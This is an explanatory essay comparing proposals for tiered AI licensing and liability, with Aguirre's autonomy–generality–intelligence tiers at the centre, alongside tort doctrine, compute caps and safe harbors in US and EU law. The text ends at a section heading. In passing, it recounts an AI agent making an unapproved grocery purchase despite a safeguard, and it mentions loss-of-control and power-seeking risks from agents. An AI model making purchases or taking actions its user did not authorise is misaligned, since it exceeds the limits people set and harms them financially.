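# Licensing and Liability for AI Graded by Autonomy and Generality

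## How law can grade AI systems by risk

Graded regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets different legal duties for different AI systems, with the heaviest duties for those that lawmakers consider most dangerous. A tier is a group of systems with the same duties, and a trigger is the fact that puts a system in its tier, such as what it does or how much it cost to build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers bank regulation as a precedent. An American bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The United States and 29 other governments endorsed the general idea for AI in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but left open the criteria for classifying systems.

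Some proposals would classify AI systems by how far they act on their own and how many different things they can do. Narrow or passive tools would face light rules. The developer of a system that acts on its own across many fields would need permission in advance, or would have to pay for any harm the system did, or both. The physicist Aguirre (2025) sets out the fullest such scheme, with five tiers, in *Keep the Future Human*.

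### Before release and after harm

The lightest requirement before release is registration, under which the developer must tell an authority about the system but doesn't need approval. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that a register lets governments see what the leading systems can do, know exactly which models their rules cover, and write later rules for particular capabilities. A license is permission that an authority must give before anyone may train or release the system. To get one, a developer may have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If nobody yet knows whether a system is safe, it can be released under registration, but under licensing it has to wait for the authority's permission.

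After harm occurs, the main legal instrument is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. It needs no new agency. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone in a common law country, including AI developers, already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Courts judge each accident on its own facts, so no official has to predict it, which helps when a technology changes faster than the rules about it.

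Tort law has serious weaknesses, though. A victim has to trace the harm back to the developer, and someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops working for harms large enough to bankrupt it. Harms such as election interference hardly fit the idea of an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that, if forced to choose, one should probably prefer regulation and let tort law fill the gap until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, went further two years later. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. That is a reason to want some duties before release, since a regulator can order a company to investigate those risks.

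### One accident, three rules

Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of a building's heating. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and acting over many steps with little human involvement.) One January weekend the agent, whose goal is to cut the gas bill, turns off the boiler. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins $90,000 of stock in the shop next door. The shopkeeper sues the agent's developer, which had tested the agent more thoroughly than its rivals test theirs but missed the flaw.

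Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the shopkeeper must prove that the developer was careless. She would probably lose on these facts. Her case would be much stronger if the developer had skipped tests that the rest of the industry runs, because courts treat departing from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

Products liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. It lets the shopkeeper argue about the agent instead of the developer's conduct. She can say that a heating controller that lets pipes freeze in January is less safe than people may reasonably expect. She might win despite all the testing, but she might not, because some of the doctrine's rules are strict and others are close to negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the blend varies considerably from state to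 state. She must first persuade the court that the agent is a product, and according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. He adds that the doctrine applies to commercial sale and distribution. It would therefore not cover harm from a model that a company ran only internally, or from one that a thief had copied.

Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it causes, however careful it was. Under this rule, the shopkeeper only has to show that the agent caused the flood, and the developer cannot defend itself by pointing to its excellent tests. American law applies strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and courts are slow to add to the list.

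Negligence is the only liability rule that clearly applies to American AI developers at present, and Ramakrishnan thinks it should remain the main one. He objects to strict liability mainly because much of a general model's benefit goes to people who pay its developer nothing. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back capabilities that society would gain from. He would, however, make the shopkeeper's case easier to prove by letting a jury find for the victim without further proof of carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned.

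The flood is a simple example because it damaged property, but agents can also cause purely financial losses. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without asking him, despite a built-in safeguard against unapproved purchases. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) uses the case to show how difficult such claims could be. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account himself, so a court might assign him part of the fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. Twelve states reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault, and 33 do the same but award nothing once that share reaches 50 or 51 percent. Negligence law also covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a user who lost far more money than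 the reporter did could still have no negligence claim.

When several parties are responsible for an accident, joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of them, and that party may then seek shares from the others. If a court holds the developer, the landlord and the firm that installed the agent all responsible, and the installer is bankrupt, the shopkeeper can still collect her full $90,000 from the developer. Aguirre wants this rule for the most dangerous AI because so many companies contribute to a single system.

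A safe harbor exempts developers from a stricter rule if they meet a certain condition. Aguirre would impose strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems, but let a developer return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is, for instance, weak, narrow or passive. Other safe harbors depend on the developer's behavior. Under SB 813, a California bill that Haykel describes, developers that passed a private audit would gain a defense against some lawsuits.

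### What can serve as a trigger

A law can grade AI systems by their use, so that software for ranking job applicants carries duties that it would not carry if used to rank songs. This ties duties closely to potential harm, but it fits general models badly because they have no single use and their developers cannot know in advance what customers will do with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the choice between regulating uses and regulating models as the key debate over frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. They instead propose regulating the large companies that build these models.

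A law can instead grade a system by how much computing power or money went into it. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

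Timing explains much of the appeal of compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while test results come only after training and effects on the public only after release, as *The California Report* observes. A duty that applies before training needs a trigger that exists by then. But compute is a loose proxy for capability, which is itself a loose proxy for danger. Some models now do better when they spend more computation on answering. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> operations on each question in a set of abstract puzzles that competent people solve in a minute or two at most. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing compute thresholds, finds that all of them depend on training and none attaches a duty to running the model.

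The remaining option is to grade a system by what it can do by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal policies of roughly this type. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, a model that crosses a capability threshold under these policies triggers stronger security and deployment controls. Capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger, but it is the hardest to measure, and it matters who measures it. *The California Report* warns, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI policy, that a rule may achieve little when each company decides alone whether the rule covers it.

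### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how far a system carries out many-step tasks or real-world actions without a person directing or approving each step. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade each from 0 to 5, adapting their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At autonomy level 0, a system acts only as a person dictates. At level 3 it handles most tasks but needs a person for the critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs nobody. Generality runs from a single task at level 1, through several unrelated fields at level 3, to every kind of human cognitive work at level 5.

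Autonomy and generality can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at autonomy 3 and generality 1. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could operate a web browser and other software tools, a 3 on both. They stress that a score applies to a system as it has been set up, so giving an existing model a browser or a memory can raise its score.

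Aguirre argues that the combination of autonomy and generality matters more than either property alone, and his argument starts from predictability. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess, so engineers know which situations to test. They cannot be as sure with a general model. GPT-4, for example, was trained to generate text but developed many abilities that its trainers did not predict. When such a model is passive, a person reads its output and can discard a bad answer. An autonomous model acts without that review, so a system with both properties can do something that nobody thought to test, and do it before anybody looks. Aguirre adds a third property, high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks, and considers the risk most acute in systems that have all three.

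This is a persuasive account of how people lose control of a machine, but it covers other harms less well. A model needs no autonomy to explain to a malicious user how to build a weapon, because the user can carry out the steps. The early lawsuits against developers of general models that Ramakrishnan surveys include claims that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves, which a chatbot can do through conversation alone. Narrow systems can be dangerous too, and Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also consider how much a system can change its surroundings, since a mistake in a simulated game does less harm than a mistake in traffic.

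Aguirre also concedes that pushing a system very hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that a highly capable general model may be easy to turn into an agent. A company could honestly claim a lightly regulated tier for a passive product that a customer makes autonomous within a week.

### Four test systems

Four systems, all of them close to things that exist, make good test cases for any rule of this kind.

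- A protein-structure predictor, modeled on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A biologist enters the sequence of a protein's building blocks and the program returns the shape into which the protein should fold. It does nothing else. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training compute at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's.
- A driverless taxi, modeled on Waymo's cars. It carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and it picks its route and reacts to traffic by itself. It can ask remote staff for help when it meets something unusual.
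- A general chat model that only answers questions. It will discuss tax law or organic chemistry or a broken dishwasher, always in text. It cannot browse the web, run programs or send messages.
- A general coding agent that works for a day unattended. An engineer asks it in the evening to move a company's billing records to a new database and comes back the following evening. In between, it plans the job, writes and runs code, looks things up online and uses the company's passwords. It may run on the same underlying model as the chat system, in which case the two have identical training compute.

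## A five-tier proposal: Keep the Future Human

Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He wants to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, until somebody can show that people would stay in control of them. His plan combines a mandatory count of the computation AI systems use, caps on that computation, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and tiered licensing.

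The first version of the plan relied on the caps. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argued that limits based on capability or risk would be complicated to define and apply, whereas anyone can count operations. The tiers appear in the rewritten essay, which Aguirre last revised on March 6, 2025, so they predate all of today's leading models. His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents (agents far more capable than people) would absorb power rather than grant it.

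### What makes a system "strong"

Aguirre classifies each system as strong or weak in each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. His examples are self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not qualify.

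Strong generality means that a system works across a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and dozens of video games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators are too narrow to qualify.

A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 meet the standard, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

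These yes-or-no tests are easier to apply than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-point scales, but they give some odd results. MuZero is strong in two properties and GPT-4 in only one, so a program that plays games falls in a stricter tier than a model that millions of people consulted about their health and finances. Aguirre's test has no intermediate rating for a program that can learn many games but nothing else.

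### The tiers

The first four tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong. Computation alone decides the fifth. ("RT" stands for risk tier.)

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may require a safety case |
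| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorized level, plus independent audits, with approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | A safety case that guarantees such a limit on risk and shows that the system meets set specifications, including cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and resistance to malicious use |
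| RT-4 | More than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The largest step is between RT-2 and RT-3. In RT-2, the authority learns that a company is training a model but cannot stop it, and the developer has to prove its case only when it wants to release the model. In RT-3, the developer needs a license to begin training, even if the model is purely for its own use.

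These duties before training depend on properties that nobody can test until afterward. Aguirre's reporting rule partly addresses this by requiring developers to declare any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or runs faster than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. The authority would then at least know which projects to ask about, but somebody would still have to predict whether the finished model will be strong in two properties or three. That prediction is easy for a company building the successor to an existing agent, but a newcomer with an unusual design could make an honest mistake.

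### Liability first, then licensing

Aguirre doubts that licensing can arrive in time. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, and he expects companies to oppose any rule strong enough to constrain them. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, he therefore starts with strict liability and its safe harbors. People can already sue developers for harm, so a legislature only has to raise the standard for the most dangerous systems, and it can do that before detailed technical rules exist. Under his proposal, judges could also order a company to halt training that clearly endangers the public.

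Licensing comes second, but he considers it the more important step. He writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public", and he points to aviation and medicines, where agencies approve products before the public can use them. Once an AI agency exists, following its rules would become the safe harbor, and the earlier safe harbors would become the lighter tiers. A system previously exempt from strict liability because it lacked one of the three properties would move into RT-2, and one that lacked two would move into RT-1.

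"Lighter" means lighter than RT-3. A company that builds a narrow agent during the first stage faces fault-based liability, much as it does today. Once the tiers take effect in the second stage, the same agent may need registration, outside audits and a safety case that several governments have approved. For many products the second stage is more demanding than the first, so a company deciding what to build would have reason to look ahead to it.

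Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a more centralized plan that would route all frontier development through a single international body and ban some kinds of AI. But he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

### The four test systems

The protein-structure predictor is easy to classify. It is weak in autonomy because it returns one answer and stops, and weak in generality because it only predicts structures. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence. With one strong property, the predictor belongs in RT-1, so its developer could train a new version without telling anyone and would need a safety case only if an authority thought the use risky enough.

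The driverless taxi has strong autonomy and weak generality, since Aguirre lists self-driving cars as an example of strong autonomy and a counterexample to strong generality. Its tier then depends on its intelligence, for which he lists cars as neither an example nor a counterexample. If a human expert at driving means a professional driver, a taxi that drives as well as a professional is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2.

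This is in tension with the chapter on liability, where Aguirre says that a self-driving car should stay under its existing regulation without enhanced liability. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns lawsuits and the other permission, but a taxi company would have to register each new driving model before training it and get an approved safety case before using it, in addition to following the vehicle rules. The simplest fix would be to let the vehicle regulator's approval count as the RT-2 approval. The table's wording would allow this, since it refers only to "national authorities".

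A worse problem is that the taxi moves up a tier by becoming safer. A car that drives less well than a professional has weak intelligence, so it belongs in RT-1, where a safety case is optional. If its engineers improve it until it matches the professional, it moves up to RT-2, where the requirements are much stricter. The intelligence test suits Aguirre's main worry, a system that outwits its supervisors, but it gives the wrong result for a car, which is dangerous when it drives badly.

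The chat model is general, and if it is current, it is also strong in intelligence, since o3, announced in 2024, already qualified. That puts it in RT-2 at least. The product itself cannot act, but strong autonomy includes a system that somebody "can easily" get to act, and this model can write commands. A customer could write a short program that passes each answer to a web browser and returns the result to the model. The test coding agent may well be the same model inside such a program. If so, the chat model is strong in all three properties and belongs in RT-3.

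It is debatable how far the "easily" clause reaches, and Aguirre's treatment of GPT-4 is the best guide. By 2023 people had built programs that let GPT-4 prompt itself through a series of steps, including AutoGPT, which Aguirre's first version cites. He still counts GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, presumably because it could not reliably complete a long task even with that help. On this reading, a model's autonomy depends on how well it would perform with tools, whether or not its developer supplies any, so removing the browser from the product would not change the tier. *Keep the Future Human* supports this strict reading elsewhere, in a note that regulators should assume people will remove any removable guardrails from widely available models, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very good. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who score a system as its developer has set it up,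 would give the chat product a lower autonomy score than the agent.

The clause closes a loophole, since otherwise a company could license a chatbot and leave its customers to build the agent. But it also means that almost no models would fall in one part of RT-2. A general, expert-level model that stays passive even after someone attaches tools to it would have to be bad at long tasks, and developers now train their leading models to be good at them. So a company that sold only a chatbot would face the same requirements as one that sold agents.

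The coding agent clearly belongs in RT-3 because it works for a day without supervision, runs on a general model, and writes software at an expert level. Its developer would have needed approval before training it, and would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before releasing it. Nobody yet knows how to give that guarantee for such a model. Aguirre accepts this because he hopes companies will not build full AGI until they can make it controllable.

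### A narrow system in the wrong field

A program that answers virology questions as well as the best specialists, and does nothing else, is narrow and passive. It has only one strong property, so it belongs in RT-1 with the protein predictor. Aguirre would probably make an exception and put it in a higher tier, because some especially risky uses deserve more scrutiny. He adds that President Biden's 2023 executive order had some of this structure for biological capabilities.

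RT-1 could handle part of the problem without an exception, since the authority may demand a safety case based on risk and use. But RT-1 imposes no duty before training, so a developer could build the virology system unannounced, and a thief could copy it before any official knew it existed. Moving the system up to RT-2 would at least require the developer to register it, and RT-3 would require a security plan.

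The exception considerably weakens the case for grading by generality. To cover misuse, the scheme also needs a trigger based on subject matter, so somebody has to write and update a list of dangerous subjects. The list would have to separate virology from related fields, which overlap with it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins, which are part of every virus, and a biologist can use a structure predictor to design a vaccine or to study how a virus enters a cell. At least in biology, regulators would again have to judge uses one at a time.

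I think a short list would be tolerable if it

 covered only the few fields in which one person with good advice could kill thousands, and Aguirre's single example suggests that he has something of that size in mind.

### The compute caps and today's models

Developers cannot use a safety case to win approval in RT-4, so a developer over either cap must wait for governments to lift it. Aguirre means the caps to prevent superintelligence, and he wants a prohibition to rest on a limit that inspectors can check. The chapter applies the caps to every AI model, although the table's wording, "any model that also exceeds" the caps, could suggest that a model must first be strong in all three properties.

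Aguirre counts computation more broadly than developers usually do. The training total includes the computation used to prepare the data and for all later fine-tuning. If a small model learned from the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. The cap on running speed applies to the computation used to produce each new output, divided by the time it took. Aguirre estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver roughly 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so the cap of 10<sup>20</sup> corresponds to about 100,000 of them working as one system. Both caps are starting values that governments could adjust.

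The chips would help with enforcement. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key and need regular permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. Without it, the chip would stop working, and so would the model running on it. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

No publicly known training run has passed the training cap. The largest listed by Epoch AI, a research institute, is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or half the cap. Epoch also found that training computation for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer would have passed the cap within about five months of Grok 4. But developers have found other ways to improve their models. According to Epoch, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because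 it concentrated on the later stages of training.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. That is under a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and low enough that his safe harbor for small models might cover them. The tier table has no such exception for low computation. Leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are general, expert-level and able to work as agents, so they belong in RT-3. The three unreleased Anthropic models described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) very probably belong there too, since the latest scores well above Fable 5.2. Under Aguirre's rules, Anthropic would have needed approval to train them.

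The disclosure has revived doubts about compute limits in general. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation, since a group with a small, unwatched cluster might soon train something dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's next large training run would take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would exceed Aguirre's cap.

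Aguirre's speed threshold gives some protection against the small cluster. His chip checks become stricter for any cluster that can reach 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, and a cluster just below that speed would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This protection would weaken as algorithms became more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, after two and a half years the same cluster could produce an equally good model in about four months.

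Aguirre's remedy is to let the international agency lower the caps as methods improve. But Epoch AI points out that even a fixed threshold catches more and more models unless regulators raise it. Epoch had already identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish nonetheless favors a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

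Aguirre grants that computation may eventually become a useless measure, and that governments would then need a more detailed system based on risk or capability. They would have to rely on tests like his three, and on the kind of line-drawing that in 2023 he hoped to avoid.

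## Safe harbors for narrow, passive and weak tools

Aguirre's liability rules require drawing some of these lines from the start, because the developer of a limited system needs a way to show that strict liability does not apply. Some laws already exempt limited tools, including certain medical software in the United States and minor administrative software in the European Union. These laws differ in what a developer has to show, whom it has to convince, and what it gains.

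### Aguirre's five safe harbors

In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists five kinds of system that would be exempt from strict liability. A system needs to fit only one of them.

- A small system stays below compute thresholds at least ten times lower than the caps. That means at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second in operation.
- A weak system performs, roughly, below the level of a human expert at the tasks it is meant for.
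- A narrow system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- A passive system can do very little without direct human involvement and control, "even under modest modification".
- A controllable system comes with a proof that it is safe, secure and controllable, or with a risk analysis showing that the expected harm is negligible.

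To claim that a system is small, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of its total training compute and its highest running speed. For the other four claims, the developer writes a safety case, and a government agency or an auditor accredited by that agency has to approve it.

A developer that qualifies for the safe harbor returns to ordinary fault-based liability but is not immune. For example, if a heating agent that could only run a boiler flooded a shop, the agent would count as narrow, but the shopkeeper could still sue for negligence.

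To qualify for the safe harbor for weak systems, a company must document that experts do the job better than its product, which presumably contradicts what its sales staff tell customers. That document would also help a victim's lawyer argue that the company knew its product made mistakes. Even full AGI can qualify for the safe harbor for controllable systems, if anyone can prove that it is controllable.

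Proving that a system is small is easy, perhaps too easy. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall under the training threshold, so some very capable agents might qualify for the safe harbor based on two numbers alone. A legislature could prevent this by setting the threshold much lower, which Aguirre's wording allows.

Aguirre also leaves open what happens when a developer never claims a harbor. He wants groups of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, to write standards on how courts should treat such cases. If a company can wait until somebody sues and then argue that its product was narrow, few companies will pay for a safety case beforehand.

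### Exemptions for a single task or a minor role

Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, has since written a simpler exemption into a model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, from July 2026, would apply products liability to AI models that work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and could cause death or other grave harm. It excludes a model that its developer designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting.

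Nobody has to apply for this exclusion. Whether a model qualifies would come up only in court, after an accident, and the bill does not say who must prove it. Because the exclusion is part of the definition of a covered model, a judge might well expect the victim to show that the model was general. Aguirre would instead have the developer show in advance that it was narrow. The exclusion removes only the bill's own rules, so an injured person could still sue for negligence or under the state's existing products liability law.

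The bill does not treat passive models more leniently. Its danger test is based on what a model could do without meaningful human control, so a chat model that only answers questions is judged as if nobody were reading the answers.

The EU's AI Act puts systems intended for certain uses, such as screening job applicants, in a high-risk class, but exempts those that have little influence on a decision. Under Article 6(3), a provider (roughly, the developer) can take its system out of that class if the system has any one of four minor roles listed on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption.

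The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how limited these roles are. A program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but one that scores the applicants, or even one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", does not. Software can give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions as preparation, but not a recommendation about a particular claimant. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in its commentary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

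The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. If it does, the high-risk duties don't apply to the provider or to the organizations that use the system. The provider must still write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, show them to the authorities if asked, and enter the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* simplified the database entry but kept the duty to register. According to the European Commission, the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, so no provider has needed the exemption yet.

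Here, too, a tool does not qualify for a safe harbor just because it is passive. A program that recommends whom to hire stays in the high-risk class even if it takes no action and a manager makes every decision. The European Commission reasons that a human in the loop does not change the system's purpose.

American medical law comes closer to exempting passive tools. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so it needs no clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions:

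- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and gene sequences.
- It works from medical information, such as lab results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

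Software that gives one specific answer, instead of options to consider, fails the third condition as the FDA reads it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that the previous guidance, from 2022, drew criticism for adding conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, however, and the agency could change its policy.

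In the FDA's examples, a single feature can determine whether the device rules apply. A program can recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays without falling under those rules, but they apply if it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history and a few test results is also outside the rules, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

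### Disclosure and an expert user

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would give a developer immunity from civil liability for errors that its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The immunity would not depend on how capable, general or autonomous the product is.

In exchange for immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and the specification covers the instructions that set its intended behavior. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. It must also tell professionals plainly where the product is known to fail. It has 30 days to update all of this after releasing a new version or discovering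 a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update caused.

The immunity covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. Here the RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, is far more generous to developers than Aguirre's plan. Suppose a law firm uses the test coding agent to calculate filing deadlines, and a flaw that the developer should have caught makes a client miss one. Under Aguirre's plan the developer would be strictly liable, and it would be liable for negligence even with a safe harbor. Under the RISE Act the client could sue only the lawyer, who had far less chance of finding the flaw.

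The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* proposes a milder reward for disclosure. A developer that tests its system, reduces the risks and publishes a data sheet would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The client could still win by proving that the developer did not take reasonable care.

Of the exemptions compared here, only Aguirre's would generally require a developer to convince an outsider in advance.

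| Exemption | Who decides whether it applies | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's safe harbors | An agency or credentialed auditor, in advance; for small systems, the developer only supplies estimates | Fault-based liability in place of strict liability |
| The model bill's single-task exclusion | A court, after harm | Freedom from the bill's own rules; other claims remain |
| Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act | The provider, subject to later checks | Freedom from the high-risk duties |
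| American clinical decision software | The developer, subject to FDA enforcement | Freedom from the medical device rules |
| The RISE Act | A court, after harm | Immunity, except for recklessness or worse |

### The protein predictor claims a safe harbor

The developer of the protein-structure predictor could most easily claim that its system is small, since AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training compute. But suppose the developer plans much larger versions and wants an exemption that will still cover them. It cannot call the predictor weak, because Aguirre lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence, so it applies for the narrow harbor.

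The safety case for a protein-shape predictor has to show that its range of tasks is limited and fixed. The design is good evidence that the range is limited, because the program accepts only protein sequences and returns only shapes. Training records can confirm that it learned from protein data alone. To show that the range is fixed, the developer can point out that the program stops learning once it is released.

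An auditor should also ask how hard it would be to retrain the model for another job. A model that has learned how proteins fold might be a good starting point for one that designs new proteins. The developer could answer by giving engineers a set budget to retrain the model and reporting how far they got.

Say the auditor approves, and a drug company then connects the predictor to a general agent. The agent proposes a protein, gets its predicted shape, revises the design a few hundred times, and orders the best version from a laboratory without asking anyone. The protein turns out to be toxic and injures a technician, who sues.

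The predictor worked exactly as its safety case described, so its developer should keep the safe harbor and be liable only for carelessness. The agent is general, autonomous and expert, so unless it qualifies for its own safe harbor, its developer and the drug company that operated it are both strictly liable. The technician can then recover the full loss from either.

Aguirre does not say whether the predictor and the agent together count as one new system. His method of counting compute suggests that they do, since the total for any output includes every model that contributed to it and the training of each. But if strict liability then extended to the makers of all the parts, no toolmaker could rely on a safe harbor, because any customer could cancel it with a few lines of code. It would make more sense to give the combination its own classification and hold liable those who built and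 ran the part that acts.

A court could identify that part by asking which component does the planning. The agent could still choose and order a protein without the predictor, though perhaps a worse one, whereas the predictor alone would do nothing until somebody typed in a sequence. The predictor therefore passes the "modest modification" test for passive systems. The general chat model fails it, because when a customer puts the model inside a program that lets it act, the model does the planning itself.

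The classification would also change if a hospital used the predictor to judge whether a patient's mutation causes disease. The FDA treats gene sequences as patterns, so a program that analyzed them for this purpose would be a medical device, however narrow it was.

### Dangerous narrow tools

A tool with only one task can still cause enormous harm. Aguirre's licensing tiers include a likely exception for an expert virology program, but his list of safe harbors does not. Until licensing began, the program would qualify as narrow, and its developer would face only fault-based liability.

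His plan partly addresses this, because it would let a judge halt a dangerous project even if the system is narrow. But someone would first have to learn of the project and go to court, and the safe harbor for narrow systems requires no filing before training begins.

The Center for Humane Technology accepts that much smaller and less general models can be dangerous, and its framework covers risky uses as well as powerful models. Its list of uses includes credit decisions, critical infrastructure, vehicles, medical devices and elections, but not biological research, so the framework could still fail to cover the virology program. The FDA's rules are better at separating dangerous narrow tools from harmless ones because experts in a single field wrote them for that field. This is a reason to let specialist regulators define the safe harbor in their own fields, at least where a mistake could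 kill people.

### Human review in name only

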